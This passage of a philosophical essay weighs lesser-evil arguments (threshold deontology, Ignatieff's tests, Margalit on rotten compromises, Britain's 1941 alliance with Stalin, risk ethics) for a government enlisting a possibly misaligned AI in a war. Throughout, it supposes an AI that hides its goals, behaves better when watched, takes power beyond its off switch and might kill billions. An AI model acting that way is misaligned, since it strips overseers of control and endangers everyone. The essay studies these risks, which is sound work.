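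If Frowe is right, a leader who admits that accepting dangerous help would be justified cannot then refuse it on grounds of conscience. He can defend refusing only by arguing that the justification fails, because the help is too dangerous or something less harmful would work. On her critics' view, he can refuse even if he grants that another leader might permissibly have accepted.

But he may have less freedom than the bystander. The bystander has no special duty to the five people on the track, whereas a government has a duty to protect its citizens. That duty does not entitle it to use forbidden means, but if the means are permitted, its citizens can reasonably ask why it isn't using them. The permission to refuse also has a limit, and Gordon-Solmon and Pummer would require him to act where millions of lives are at stake and the harm on the other side is small.

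### Moore and Alexander on the threshold

A rule with a multiplier is a kind of threshold deontology, which Michael Moore defends and Larry Alexander criticises. In *Deontology at the Threshold*, Alexander (2000) notes that past the threshold the forbidden act may become mandatory, not just permissible.

The threshold can be fixed or can vary with how serious the wrong is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the second version with the example that it takes much less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. The difference matters most once the threshold has been crossed. Suppose the threshold is fixed at 1,000 lives, 1,200 people are in danger, and only the totals count from then on. A government could then kill 1,199 people to save the 1,200. With a multiplier of 4, where the lives saved must be more than four times the deaths caused, it could never cause 300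 or more deaths to save them, even as a side effect. Walzer writes of utilitarianism returning in an emergency, but it is unclear which version he would accept.

Alexander and Moore point out that the multiplier's sliding threshold may give exactly the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism in which an agent counts the harm he causes more heavily than other harm. This may disappoint anyone who adopted deontology to avoid adding up consequences. But the verdicts differ if Gordon-Solmon and Pummer are right about the range in which either choice is permitted, because a consequentialist of this sort must always choose the option with the better total.

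Alexander's more basic complaint is that thresholds are arbitrary, since there seems to be no reason why torture should become permissible at 1,000 lives and not at 900 or 2,000. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (Moore 2018) reports the charge that deontologists add thresholds to save their theory from devastating counterexamples, and that nothing else in the theory supports them. Moore thinks whether the charge succeeds depends on a more basic issue about deontology.

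How easily a threshold can be explained depends on how a prohibition works. If a prohibition is only a very weighty reason, a large enough opposing reason can outweigh it, and the threshold is the point where this happens. That point may be vague, but so is the number of grains that make a heap. Some deontologists follow Joseph Raz in thinking that a rule can also exclude certain reasons from consideration. If the prohibition on torture excludes the good that torture would do, it is much harder to explain why that good should count again once a thousand lives are at stake.

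Alexander also raises a puzzle about cases just below the threshold. Suppose killing an innocent person becomes permissible when it would save at least 1,000 lives, and 999 people are trapped by a danger that only the death of one innocent man would avert. Nobody may kill him. But if a rescuer drags one more person into the danger, the threshold is met, and the rescuer may kill the man to save all 1,000. The rescuer seems to have made a forbidden killing permissible by endangering someone who had been safe.

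Calling the threshold vague does not solve this. If nobody knows exactly where it is, the rescuer can drag in 500 people to be certain of crossing it.

The best answer is to assess the whole plan before it starts, by comparing it with what would happen without it. Without the plan, 999 people die and the thousandth goes home. The plan therefore prevents only 999 deaths, however many people are in the danger zone when the killing takes place, so it fails the test. A person cannot add to the harm he prevents by first creating some of it. Walzer similarly objected that the Americans justified bombing Hiroshima by counting deaths that they were themselves threatening to cause.

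In the remaining case, somebody else arrives after the rescuer has dragged in the thousandth person. The newcomer faces 1,000 deaths, and a threshold deontologist should probably admit that he may kill. That is less strange than it sounds, because the newcomer did nothing to create the situation and most of the blame for the killing belongs to the rescuer. But the rescuer gains no special right to finish what he began. Thomson similarly concluded that a surgeon who had caused his five patients' organ failure had no more right than any other doctor to cut up a healthy man to save them.

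### Ignatieff's tests for emergency measures

The rule assumes an honest agent with reliable figures, whereas Michael Ignatieff, a Canadian historian who later led his country's Liberal Party, was more interested in frightened governments with unreliable figures. His book *The Lesser Evil* (2004) grew out of the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and examines what a democracy may do to defend itself against terrorism.

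Ignatieff does not mean quite what Gordon-Solmon and Pummer mean by a lesser evil. In *Democracy and the Lesser Evil*, the opening chapter, he says that killing an innocent person to save hundreds might be the lesser evil and would still be wrong. That puts him close to Walzer on dirty hands. He offers no multiplier, and holds that neither rights nor necessity should always win. Instead, he proposes that governments put coercive measures through a series of tests:

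- whether the measure violates individual dignity, which rules out torture and extrajudicial execution altogether;
- whether it is really necessary to depart from existing legal standards, and whether doing so damages the country's institutions;
- whether it will make citizens safer in the long run, including its effects on political support;
- whether the government has tried less coercive measures and seen them fail;
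- whether legislatures and courts have examined it openly, either at the time or as soon as possible afterwards;
- whether it respects international obligations and the considered views of allies.

Some real policies would have failed these tests. After September 11 the United States detained nearly 5,000 foreigners, mostly single men of Muslim or Arab origin, and Ignatieff reports that none turned out to merit a terrorism charge. He thinks the first response to an emergency is usually wrong.

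Ignatieff also distrusts the person making the calculation. In Euripides' play, Medea kills her children and claims that she is sparing them a crueller death at the hands of strangers. She also wants revenge on their father, and the audience never learns how true her claim is. Ignatieff concludes that almost any act can pass for a lesser evil if the person committing it has only himself to persuade, so he wants governments to defend their measures to people who are free to reject them. Anyone who applies the rule by himself has the same problem as Medea, because a slightly optimistic estimate of P or H will give him the answer he wants.

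The main objection is that lesser evils become habits. Ignatieff takes it seriously in his second chapter, "The Ethics of Emergency", and provides much of the evidence for it. Colombian governments suspended the constitution so often that emergency rule became the norm. Civil libertarians complain that police later use counterterrorism powers against ordinary criminals.

Abraham Lincoln had mocked this worry in 1863, when he defended his suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention before a judge. He wrote that he could no more believe Americans would permanently lose their liberties than that a sick man would acquire a taste for emetics and keep taking them once he was well. He was right in the short term, since habeas corpus came back after the Civil War and the Supreme Court condemned what he had done in 1866. But Franklin Roosevelt's government cited Lincoln's military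 commissions when it tried German saboteurs in 1942, and they served as a precedent again for George W. Bush's tribunals.

Ignatieff's remedies are to keep such measures few, give them expiry dates and let judges review every detention. In *The Lesser Evil*, a review in the *New York Times*, Steel (2004) wrote that Ignatieff tells readers how to do terrible things for a righteous cause and feel good about it. This is a little unfair, because Ignatieff insists that the acts remain wrong. But a frightened legislature may well treat a list of tests as a formality. Garrard, by contrast, in *Ignatieff on War*, finds it plausible that a democracy that refused to compromise any right would leave itself open to destruction. The danger of bad habits is a strong reason to give these measures expiry dates, but a weaker reason to refuse one that a country needs to survive.

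Expiry dates work only for measures that a government can end. Ignatieff expects governments to make mistakes, and says they must admit when a lesser evil has become a greater one and reverse course. In the working case, the state would be handing over its means of reversing course. A parliament could pass a law ending the AI's authority in six months, but if the AI had hidden goals and enough power to pursue them, the law might have no effect. It is hard to see how enlisting the AI could pass Ignatieff's second test, even if it passed all the others.

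### What a government would have to know

None of these writers applied the rule to a possibly misaligned AI. To do so, a government would first have to restate the rule in terms of expected harms rather than known ones.

Suppose the enemy intends to kill two million people. The general staff puts the chance of the enemy succeeding at 90% if the state fights on alone and at 30% if it enlists the AI, after allowing for the possibility that the AI will fail. If those are the only choices, enlisting the AI prevents 1.2 million expected deaths. With k at 4, the expected harm from the AI must be below 300,000 deaths. If an AI with hidden goals would kill ten million people who would otherwise have been safe, the chance that it has such goals must be below 3%.

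An evaluator who puts that chance at 1% should therefore approve the plan, and a colleague who puts it at 5% should reject it. In the working case the evaluators disagree by at least this much, and they have no test that would settle the disagreement in time. They also can't tell whether the AI would kill ten million people or none, and the permissible probability shrinks as the number of deaths grows. If creating a new danger requires a multiplier of 20 instead of 4, the limit falls to 0.6%, and the first evaluator should reject the plan too.

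The government would also need to find out what the enemy intends, because the figure of two million doesn't apply if surrender would only change who governs. It would have to compare using the AI with the best alternative, which might be negotiation rather than fighting on. And it would have to read the plan closely enough to tell whether it depends on killing civilians. If it does, k is 100, and the plan could be justified only if it deliberately killed fewer than 12,000 people, even if the AI were perfectly loyal.

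Expected harm may also be the wrong measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, this kind of calculation may give implausible weight to tiny probabilities of enormous disasters, and it fits poorly with absolute prohibitions and with permissions to do less than the best. In *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*, Lazar and Graham (2019) address these permissions. They argue that a lesser evil is often permitted but not required, whereas standard decision theory always requires the best option, so deontologists need a different way to assess choices under uncertainty.

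A government could instead refuse to kill unless it is sure beyond reasonable doubt that the killing is permissible. Lazar considers this kind of standard, modelled on the one in criminal trials, in *In dubious battle* and argues that it cannot be made to work. It would rule out using the AI in the working case, since the evaluators' suspicion is a reasonable doubt. But criminal courts can insist on such certainty because acquitting a guilty person is usually a smaller mistake than punishing an innocent one, whereas a government that waits for certainty about the AI may be letting two million people die.

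The government needs an upper limit on the expected harm, rather than a precise probability. It must be able to defend that limit to someone who would rather refuse the AI's help, and the limit multiplied by k must be smaller than the harm the AI would prevent. If the evaluators can't give such a limit, the government has not shown that it has a lesser-evil justification. Frowe's duty to act applies only where there is such a justification, so a leader could refuse the AI's help on these grounds without having to refute her argument.

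## Accepting help from an evil ally, as Britain did in 1941

A government that calculates expected harm treats a suspect AI as a hazard, like floodwater. If the AI has goals of its own, it is more like an ally whose interests match the state's for the moment. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Britain accepted the Soviet Union as such an ally, although Joseph Stalin's government had killed millions of its own people. Even writers who condemn many of the alliance's consequences think Britain was right to form it, though they disagree about why.

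### What Churchill knew and what he said

Churchill had opposed Soviet communism from the start. He supported military intervention in the Russian civil war, hoping to overthrow the Bolsheviks, and backed resistance to them well into the 1920s. The British philosopher John Gray wrote in The New York Review of Books in 2010 that Churchill may not have known the details of Stalin's killings but was fully aware of what kind of tyranny Stalin ran. Churchill also had no reason to think Stalin loyal, since Stalin had made a pact with Hitler in 1939.

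Decoded German messages had warned Churchill that Hitler was about to invade the Soviet Union. The night before the invasion, according to HistoryDraft's *Winston Churchill*, Churchill told his private secretary, John Colville, that he would at least make a favourable reference to the Devil if Hitler invaded Hell.

Churchill's broadcast on 22 June was less favourable than the joke suggests. According to Papers Past's *Violation of Frontiers*, a New Zealand newspaper report from the next day, he called the Nazi regime "indistinguishable from the worst features of Communism" and refused to take back anything he had said against communism in 25 years. But in *The German Invasion of Russia*, Churchill (1941) went on to say that the past, with its crimes and follies, "flashes away". He promised aid to any man or state that fought Nazism, and swore never to negotiate with Hitler.

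Churchill gave his practical reason near the end of his speech. He said Hitler wanted to destroy Russian power so that he could bring his army and air force back from the east and invade Britain. He concluded that "the Russian danger is therefore our danger."

This reason is better than the rhetoric about the past. Stalin's victims still had claims against him after Hitler attacked the Soviet Union. But Churchill was helping ordinary Russians defend their homes, and on the first day of the alliance he did so without pretending that their government was decent.

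### What makes a compromise rotten

In *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit (2005) sets out which pacts a government should refuse. He starts by defining compromise, which in a thin sense is any deal that suits both sides. In the Bible, for example, Abraham buys a burial place for 400 silver shekels. If it was worth 450 to him and 200 to the seller, any price in between would have left both better off.

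Margalit is interested in a fuller kind of compromise, in which two sides end a deadlock by each giving up something real, even though each believes that with enough sacrifice it could have everything. Neither coerces the other, and each grants that the other's point of view has some legitimacy. Margalit notes that "compromise" originally meant mutual promises, and that such cooperation requires trust.

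Margalit calls a compromise rotten if it establishes or maintains a regime of cruelty and humiliation, where humiliation means treating human beings as if they were not human. The victims usually have no part in the agreement. He singles out this combination because he thinks morality depends on the idea of a shared humanity, which systematic cruelty and humiliation destroy.

Margalit's test case is the United States Constitution, which allowed the import of slaves until 1808 and required the return of enslaved people who escaped to other states. Its framers might have believed in good faith that the union would end slavery sooner. Margalit replies that the end would have to be in sight within a generation, because nobody may impose a lifetime of oppression on some people to benefit later generations. In 2005 he thought that the Constitution pushed this test to its limit. His talk *On Compromise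 and Rotten Compromises* (Margalit, 2009), about his book of the same name, gave a firmer answer, comparing slavery to a cockroach that ruins the whole bowl of soup.

Margalit says that a government should avoid rotten compromises "come what may", but in the 2005 lectures he admits that this is an overstatement. A government may accept one if, and only if, it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation, so securing peace or prosperity is not enough. This position is close to threshold deontology, except that only evils of the same kind count towards the threshold. He repeated the stricter version in 2009, so it is hard to tell how much he relies on the exception.

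### Munich and the Soviet alliance

At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed to let Hitler take the Sudetenland, a German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Czech representatives came to the city but were not allowed to take part or even present their case. Margalit calls the agreement rotten, but not because of its terms. He thinks the democratic German government of the 1920s would have had a moral argument, even if a flawed one, had it asked for the region in the name of self-determination. He also does not object to the motive of the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, who wanted peace. He calls Chamberlain's trust in a habitual liar "an empirical blunder, not a moral sin".

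The agreement was rotten because Hitler signed it. Margalit calls Nazism radical evil, meaning that the Nazis did evil and also tried to destroy the idea of morality by denying that people share a common humanity. He thinks this should have been clear by 1938. Taken literally, his objection would rule out even a deal with Hitler to exchange wounded prisoners, which seems too strict.

Stalin also ran a regime of cruelty and humiliation, and Gray quotes Margalit's figures for it. Stalin's policies caused the famine of 1932–1933, which killed some six million people, and the purge of 1937–1938 killed 700,000. Before the war the Soviet secret police had about 350,000 men, while the Gestapo had about 8,000 torturers. Margalit concludes that Stalin's record was worse than Hitler's by ordinary standards, and that people who defended the alliance as a lesser evil "were all wrong at the time". He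 thinks Churchill was right because Hitler's evil was of a different kind. Stalin's followers kept the vision of a classless society for all humanity, however perversely they pursued it, whereas the Nazis divided humanity into fixed races.

*Who was worse, Hitler or Stalin?*, in the New York Review of Books, describes how commonly people assume that Stalin killed more people than Hitler overall. Margalit needs only the narrower claim that Stalin had killed more before the alliance. Even if true, this does not refute the lesser-evil argument, because Britain had to choose its ally by what each regime was likely to do next. By the end of 1941 the Nazis had killed a million Jews in the Soviet Union and the Baltic states, and in 1942 they shot another 700,000.

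Gray agrees that Churchill chose correctly but rejects Margalit's explanation. In his view, Churchill faced two radical evils, and in June 1941 communism was the lesser. His evidence comes mainly from Lenin. In August 1918 Lenin ordered that priests, richer peasants and "other doubtful elements" be interned in concentration camps, and that at least a hundred of the richer peasants be hanged in public. He spoke of cleaning Russia of vermin. Gray infers that, for Lenin, morality did not apply to large parts of humanity. A reviewer in Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, similarly questions whether killing an innocent Jew because Jews do not count is so much worse than killing an innocent bourgeois because he stands in the way of revolution.

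If Gray is right, a ban on all pacts with radical evil would have forbidden Britain's alliance with Stalin as well as the Munich agreement. The defence of the alliance then has to be that Hitler was the worse and more urgent danger. This seems the better defence anyway, because the difference between a race that can never be accepted and a class that is supposed to disappear would have meant little to the peasants who were hanged.

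Another problem is that British aid helped Stalin's regime to survive, and Margalit defines an agreement that maintains an inhuman regime as rotten. Commonweal suggests that his real rule may be to make no agreements with inhuman regimes unless they help to fight even worse ones. In that case the case for the alliance depends on this exception, and "worse" has to mean something other than having more past victims.

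### What the alliance cost other people

Margalit condemns the agreement that Churchill, Roosevelt and Stalin reached at Yalta in February 1945, because it accepted Stalin's cruel and humiliating rule over Eastern Europe. As Gray points out, Soviet troops had already occupied Poland and were approaching Berlin, and the Western Allies could do nothing to change that. Margalit objects that signing the agreement gave Soviet rule legitimacy.

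Patrick Porter, who teaches international security, is more forgiving in Engelsberg Ideas' *Winston Churchill, arch-pragmatist*. Churchill believed throughout the war that he had to make concessions to keep Stalin's help, even if others suffered for it. He kept silent in public about Soviet guilt for the massacre of Polish officers and intellectuals at Katyn. In October 1944 he bargained with Stalin over a Soviet sphere in Eastern Europe. Porter accepts that these deals betrayed whole populations, but notes that critics have condemned them for decades while offering few constructive alternatives.

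That is a fair defence of accepting what the Red Army had already done, but it does not excuse the forced repatriations that followed Yalta. Between 1945 and 1947 British and American forces sent more than two million displaced people to the Soviet Union against their will. Some had collaborated with the Nazis, but most were Soviet soldiers whom the Germans had captured, and some had never been Soviet citizens. Commonweal says most of the soldiers died horribly. The public did not learn of the operation for nearly thirty years.

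Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, argued that handing these people over was necessary to get some 25,000 British and American prisoners home safely and to stay on good terms with the Soviets. Gray quotes Margalit as saying there is "not a shred of evidence" that the Soviets threatened reprisals, or that refusing would have ended the alliance. The Allies also could not claim to be powerless, because they were holding these people and their own soldiers handed them over. Britain could be right to accept Stalin's help in 1941 and still be wrong to give him what he asked for in 1945.

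### Help that replaces a crime

Soviet help also affected what Britain could justify doing. Walzer argues that bombing German cities was no longer justified by mid-1942, partly because of the damage the Red Army had done to Germany. He does not dwell on the fact that this help came from a mass murderer, but his argument implies that a government that could survive by accepting such help cannot claim it has no choice but to kill civilians.

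In practice Britain did both. In the broadcast that offered aid to Russia, Churchill also promised to bomb Germany by day and night, dropping more bombs each month. He had some excuse, because nobody knew whether the Soviet Union would last until winter, and an ally that might collapse within weeks was not yet a reasonable alternative to bombing. That excuse weakened as the Red Army held out.

Relying on the Soviet Union also involved bloodshed. The National's *Let's not make a deal* describes Stalin as throwing away the lives of his own subjects by the million. Porter thinks that Soviet entry into the war against Japan, which the Allies secured with concessions at Yalta, hastened Japan's surrender but killed more people than the atomic bombs did. Most Soviet citizens would have faced the German invasion whether or not Britain helped them, so Britain did not choose their deaths by joining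 them. But a leader who considers only the crimes that an alliance spares him from committing will overlook those his ally commits.

The same reasoning could favour enlisting a suspect AI. Suppose the ministers in the working case would otherwise burn the rival's cities. If they refused the AI to keep their consciences clear and then burned the cities, they would be acting wrongly by Walzer's principles, provided enlisting the AI was permissible. The argument does not apply if they would otherwise negotiate or surrender, since neither is a crime. It would not persuade an absolutist either, because he has ruled out burning the cities and would compare enlisting the AI with surrendering.

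### How a suspect AI differs from Stalin

Neither Margalit nor these reviewers discuss AI, so comparing it with Stalin means extending their arguments. One difference favours the AI. Churchill knew that Stalin had murdered people on a vast scale, and by embracing him he risked condoning those murders. The AI in the working case may have harmed nobody. If so, the government would not betray any past victims by accepting its help, and suspecting it of hidden goals is not a reason to treat it as guilty.

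A clean record is less reassuring, however, if the AI behaves better when it thinks someone is watching. Stalin's record was terrible, but Churchill could tell from it what sort of partner he was getting. Stalin also plainly wanted to survive the German invasion, and nobody had to trust him to believe that. The AI's plan might save the state because the AI wants what the state wants, or because the plan would give it access it needs for something else. Churchill promised aid to anyone who was fighting Nazism, and he could see who was. That test might not reveal an AI's hidden goals, because an AI that had them might fight the rival just as hard as a loyal AI would.

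The two partners also differ in where their power comes from. The Red Army existed before the alliance and would have existed without it. Britain sent supplies but kept its own forces, courts and parliament, so it could have refused to send the prisoners back. In the working case, the state would create most of the AI's power and give up the off switch. If the AI later demanded something as shameful as forced repatriation, the government might be unable to refuse, so its decision to accept help would also be a decision about every later demand. The government would be responsible for much more of what followed than Britain was for Stalin's rule over Poland.

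A government that carelessly trusted a treacherous AI would be morally at fault, even if nobody could have proved beforehand that the AI was evil. Margalit's treatment of Munich might suggest that the government was guilty only of a blunder. He blames Chamberlain for failing to recognise radical evil when the signs were clear, not for trusting someone untrustworthy, and the evaluators have no such clear signs. But Chamberlain did not know that he was gambling, whereas these ministers would have a written warning from their own experts, and many of the people they exposed to the danger would have had no say.

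### Whether an AI can be a party to a pact

A compromise in Margalit's full sense requires two parties who make promises and concessions to each other. A loyal AI carries out the state's purposes, so there is only one party, and the government concedes nothing by using it, just as it concedes nothing by using a radar station. A misaligned AI may have its own aims, which would give the two sides something to bargain over. But as long as the AI hides its goals, the government cannot know what it is giving up, or even that it is bargaining, whereas Chamberlain knew that Hitler wanted Czech territory.

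The government could try to turn the arrangement into a real pact by asking the AI what it wants and openly offering some of it. Margalit thinks an enemy can sometimes deserve this kind of recognition, when it has concerns that the other side can try to understand. But the evaluators could not check whether the AI's answer was true, and it is unclear whether an AI's assurance would be a promise or only a prediction of what it will do. Stalin broke promises too, including one about elections in Eastern Europe, but other governments could still say what he had promised and hold him responsible for breaking his word.

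Margalit's conditions for a rotten compromise apply to enlisting an AI even if that is not strictly a compromise, because he objects to the regime that an agreement produces. A government that set up a cruel and humiliating regime by itself would do at least as much wrong as one that agreed to it with a partner. His exception for preventing much worse cruelty and humiliation is not available if the enemy plans only to replace the government. It may be available if the enemy plans a massacre, but the government would also have to ask how long people might have to live under the AI if the evaluators' suspicion is right. A state that has given up the off switch could not name a date when the AI's rule might end, whereas the framers of the Constitution could at least name 1808 as the year when Congress might end the import of slaves.

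## Whether saving one community can justify a risk to everyone

Britain's alliance with Stalin exposed millions of people to a tyrant, but nobody feared that it might end human life. Enlisting a possibly misaligned AI could carry that danger. An AI that used a state's weapons, computers and money to pursue its own goals might harm people in every country, and the government would risk this to save one community.

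### What would be wrong with taking the risk

The British ministers who ordered the bombing of German cities knew that innocent people would die, whereas ministers in the working case would know only that the AI might have goals of its own and that innocent people might die as a result. If the AI is loyal, it may never hurt anyone outside the war.

People impose small risks on each other all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of driving a friend to the airport, which is permissible even though it might kill a pedestrian. But it also describes someone who recklessly endangers another person and, by luck, does her no harm. A deontologist can say he violated her rights anyway. If so, a government that gambled with foreigners' lives could wrong them even if none of them were harmed.

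Recklessness describes this wrong better than murder does. As Benbaji explains the law, a reckless person foresees a risk of harm and takes it without adequate justification. A negligent person fails to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable risk, and may never have thought about it. Ministers whose own evaluators had warned them could not claim they had never thought of the danger. They would be reckless if they took the risk without an adequate reason.

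The bombs fell on Germans, whose country was the source of the threat, but a misaligned AI could also kill neutrals and the state's own citizens. Churchill could have stopped the bombing at any time, whereas a government that had given up the off switch could not stop the AI.

Ministers might blame the AI for whatever it did, but Walzer rejects a similar excuse in a footnote about nuclear weapons. He imagines a computer that automatically fires missiles at the enemy's cities if the enemy attacks first. The defending side's leaders might hold the enemy responsible for both attacks, because nobody on their own side would make a decision between the two. Walzer replies that whoever designed or ordered the program would be responsible for the second attack, having planned it and intended it to happen under certain conditions. His reason does not fully apply to the ministers in the working case,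 who would not have planned or intended the AI's crimes. They would be responsible for giving it power after a warning, much as a man who suspects that his dog bites is responsible for letting it off the lead.

### People who have no part in the threat

Sandin reports three features that Statman finds in the usual examples of supreme emergency. The danger threatens a particular community, not just many unrelated people. It comes from someone with malicious intent, unlike an earthquake or an asteroid. The normally forbidden acts harm members of the group that poses the threat, not innocent bystanders.

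In the working case, an enemy does threaten a particular community. But the act meant to save that community would endanger everyone in the world, and almost all of them are bystanders.

This matters a great deal if the exception is a form of self-defence, as Statman thinks it would have to be. A person may kill ten culpable attackers to save himself, but may not use a bystander as a human shield. Benbaji adds that, for the same reason, the United States may not divert an asteroid from New York to Libya, even to save hundreds of thousands of New Yorkers. Statman concludes that self-defence does not justify killing even enemy civilians, since a street cleaner or a small child is not responsible for a threat merely by being German. People in neutral countries do not even share the enemy's nationality.

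However, diverting the asteroid to Libya would certainly kill people there. Suppose instead that pushing it away from New York had only a one-in-a-million chance of sending it to Libya. Refusing to push it would seem too scrupulous. So a government may sometimes impose a risk on bystanders, but it cannot justify the risk by anything they have done. It has to show that the risk is small enough given the good the action would do.

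Sandin asks whether the exception could apply when there is no enemy. In his example, a deadly flu virus is emerging among farmers who live close to their pigs and ducks. The farmers know nothing about it, and there is no time to explain. Another community will be almost wiped out unless it isolates the farmers or force-feeds them drugs whose side effects are sometimes lethal. Sandin thinks a version of Walzer's doctrine could cover this case, since a disease can destroy a community as an army can. However, he doubts that the doctrine is defensible. He adds that it would be wrong to expose the farmers to great risks to reduce the other community's risk very slightly.

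In the working case the proportions are reversed, because using the AI might greatly reduce the danger to the state while only slightly raising the danger to each outsider. But the farmers are few and are at least the source of the virus, whereas the AI would endanger billions of people who are not the source of the state's danger.

### The worse-disaster limit

In "Emergency Ethics", Walzer sets one limit on what leaders may do in a supreme emergency. They must not bring about an even worse disaster. He writes that a threatened community faces a loss "greater than any we can imagine, except for the destruction of humanity itself". According to Sandin, the destruction of humanity is Walzer's only example of a worse disaster.

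If nothing else counts as worse, the limit is too weak. Sandin imagines that the only way to save a fairly small community would kill, say, everyone above a certain age, there and in other communities. The deaths would far outnumber the people in the community, but they would be so scattered that no community or way of life ended. Walzer's ranking seems to permit this, which Sandin finds counterintuitive. Likewise, an AI that killed a billion people spread across every nation might not breach the limit, because humanity and its communities would survive. A more defensible limit would treat the loss of several communities, or of a very large number of lives, as worse than the loss of one community.

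The limit also rules out certain outcomes, but a leader has to act before he knows what the outcome will be. Sandin asks how anyone could know that the limit is met. He recalls that the scientists who built the atomic bomb seriously considered whether it might set off a chain reaction throughout the Earth's atmosphere. They ruled this out by calculation, but Sandin asks what would have followed if they had been wrong. Even if the atomic bombing of Japan had been necessary in a real supreme emergency, its justification would have depended on that calculation. He adds that emergencies are usually urgent and chaotic, which makes it harder for leaders to foresee the consequences of their actions.

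The scientists could at least calculate from known physics. The evaluators in the working case have no comparable theory of what a trained system will do with power it has never had. They have its past behaviour, which may change when the system recognises a test, and some readings of its internal states that they can't fully explain. They could not rule out a catastrophe nearly as confidently.

One response to such uncertainty is the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventing serious and irreversible harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that this principle, together with the human right to life, already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on the size of the risk. If they are right, a government that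 released a suspect AI from its safeguards would be doing the opposite of what international law requires.

But the government could refuse the AI as a precaution against extinction or accept it as a precaution against the destruction of the community, so it still has to compare the two dangers. Sandin notes that writers on the precautionary principle have long discussed the problem that an attempt to avoid one catastrophe may cause another.

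### An example with numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A community of 70 million people has a 50% chance of destruction, and destruction would kill everyone in it. Enlisting an AI would cut that chance to 10%. If the AI has hidden goals, however, it might kill all 8 billion people on Earth. The expected number of lives saved is

0.40 × 70 million = 28 million

The expected losses cancel this gain when the added risk of global catastrophe reaches

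28 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.35%

This is about one chance in 286. If the evaluators think the risk is higher than that, the plan loses more lives than it saves, on average.

The average doesn't show how unevenly the plan would affect people. At the break-even point, a citizen's chance of being killed falls from 50% to a little over 10%, while a foreigner's rises by 0.35 percentage points. About 99% of the people the plan endangers are foreigners, who gain nothing from it unless the enemy threatens them too.

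The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a principle from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that applies to this unevenness. On his view, others may expose a person to a risk only as part of a fair social practice of sharing risks from which she herself benefits. Road traffic can meet this condition, because the people it endangers also benefit from it. Using the AI seems to fail it. A defender could reply that foreigners would benefit from a general rule that let any community take such a gamble in its own emergency, since they might one day need to take one themselves. But the risks would add up. If twenty communities each took a separate gamble with a 0.35% chance of killing everyone, the chance that at least one of them did so would be almost 7%.

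A threshold deontologist would set the limit on added risk below 0.35%. The limit would be about 0.09% with the illustrative multiplier of 4 for foreseen harm, and 0.02% with a multiplier of 20 for creating a new danger.

Walzer would object to measuring the loss of a community by counting its dead, because he thinks a community is worth more than the lives of its present members. But a catastrophe that killed everyone would destroy every community. If we count the world's roughly 200 states as the communities at stake, cutting the danger to one of them by 40 percentage points saves 0.4 of a community on average, and an added risk of 0.2% to all 200 cancels this. Counting communities instead of lives therefore lowers the limit on acceptable risk, at least in this example. Walzer might refuse to do this sum, since he declined to put numbers on the wager of 1940.

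In a preface written after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Walzer considers the argument that a short war would have done less harm than containing Saddam Hussein indefinitely. He thinks the calculation favoured war only if one was optimistic about the harm the war would probably do, and that a government is not morally allowed such optimism when it imposes the risks on other people. By that standard, if some evaluators put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and others at 2%, ministers could not adopt the lower figure merely because it would let them go ahead.

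### Absolute rules when the outcome is uncertain

An absolutist would ignore the 28 million if the plan required murder. But ministers might not know whether it did, for example if the AI told them that a hospital was a barracks. An absolutist might also want a separate rule against endangering humanity. For either rule, he has to say how likely the forbidden result must be before the rule applies.

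Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three possible answers and finds serious problems with each. If the rule forbids any act with the slightest chance of being the forbidden kind, it forbids almost everything. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to break a promise could hardly do anything, because any act might break a promise he has forgotten. If the rule applies only when the agent is certain, it almost never applies, and ministers could approve a plan that was 99% likely to be a massacre if the benefits were large enough.

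The remaining answer is to set a limit somewhere between zero and certainty. Any particular limit looks arbitrary and also leads to a puzzle from *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case, two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. He believes he should kill deliberate attackers but must never kill someone who endangers others innocently, and he can't tell whether the skiers know what they are doing.

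Suppose the limit is a 10% chance of killing an innocent person, and each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent. The marksman may then shoot either skier. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is just over 15%, so it seems he may not shoot both. If he judges each shot separately, he may still shoot both, one at a time. Yet if he could hit both skiers with one bullet, that single shot would exceed the limit. It is hard to believe that the morality of killing them depends on how many bullets he uses.

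Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply that the limit should apply to each possible victim separately. Neither skier faces more than an 8% chance of being killed while innocent, so the marksman may shoot both, with one bullet or two. This solves the original puzzle, but Huemer shows that it gives terrible results elsewhere. He imagines a soldier in a just war with three ways to end it, each of which would save many times more lives than it cost:

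- shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent noncombatant;
- bomb a building with 500 people inside, who have a 10% chance of all being innocent noncombatants;
- let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people.

If the limit for each person is 10%, the soldier may not shoot the brother. But he may destroy the city, since nobody in the ten cities faces more than a 10% chance of being killed. Huemer thinks shooting the brother is clearly the least objectionable option and destroying a city the worst.

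Enlisting an AI has the same structure. In the numerical example, the AI adds only a 0.35% risk for each person on Earth, so even a limit of 1% per person would allow it. A per-person limit doesn't account for the fact that everyone would die together.

An absolutist could instead apply the limit to everything an agent does, or to a whole policy. Huemer objects that this would require abolishing criminal justice. Even if courts convicted people only when the chance of their innocence was a thousandth of the limit, the chance of convicting at least one innocent person over millions of trials would almost certainly exceed the limit.

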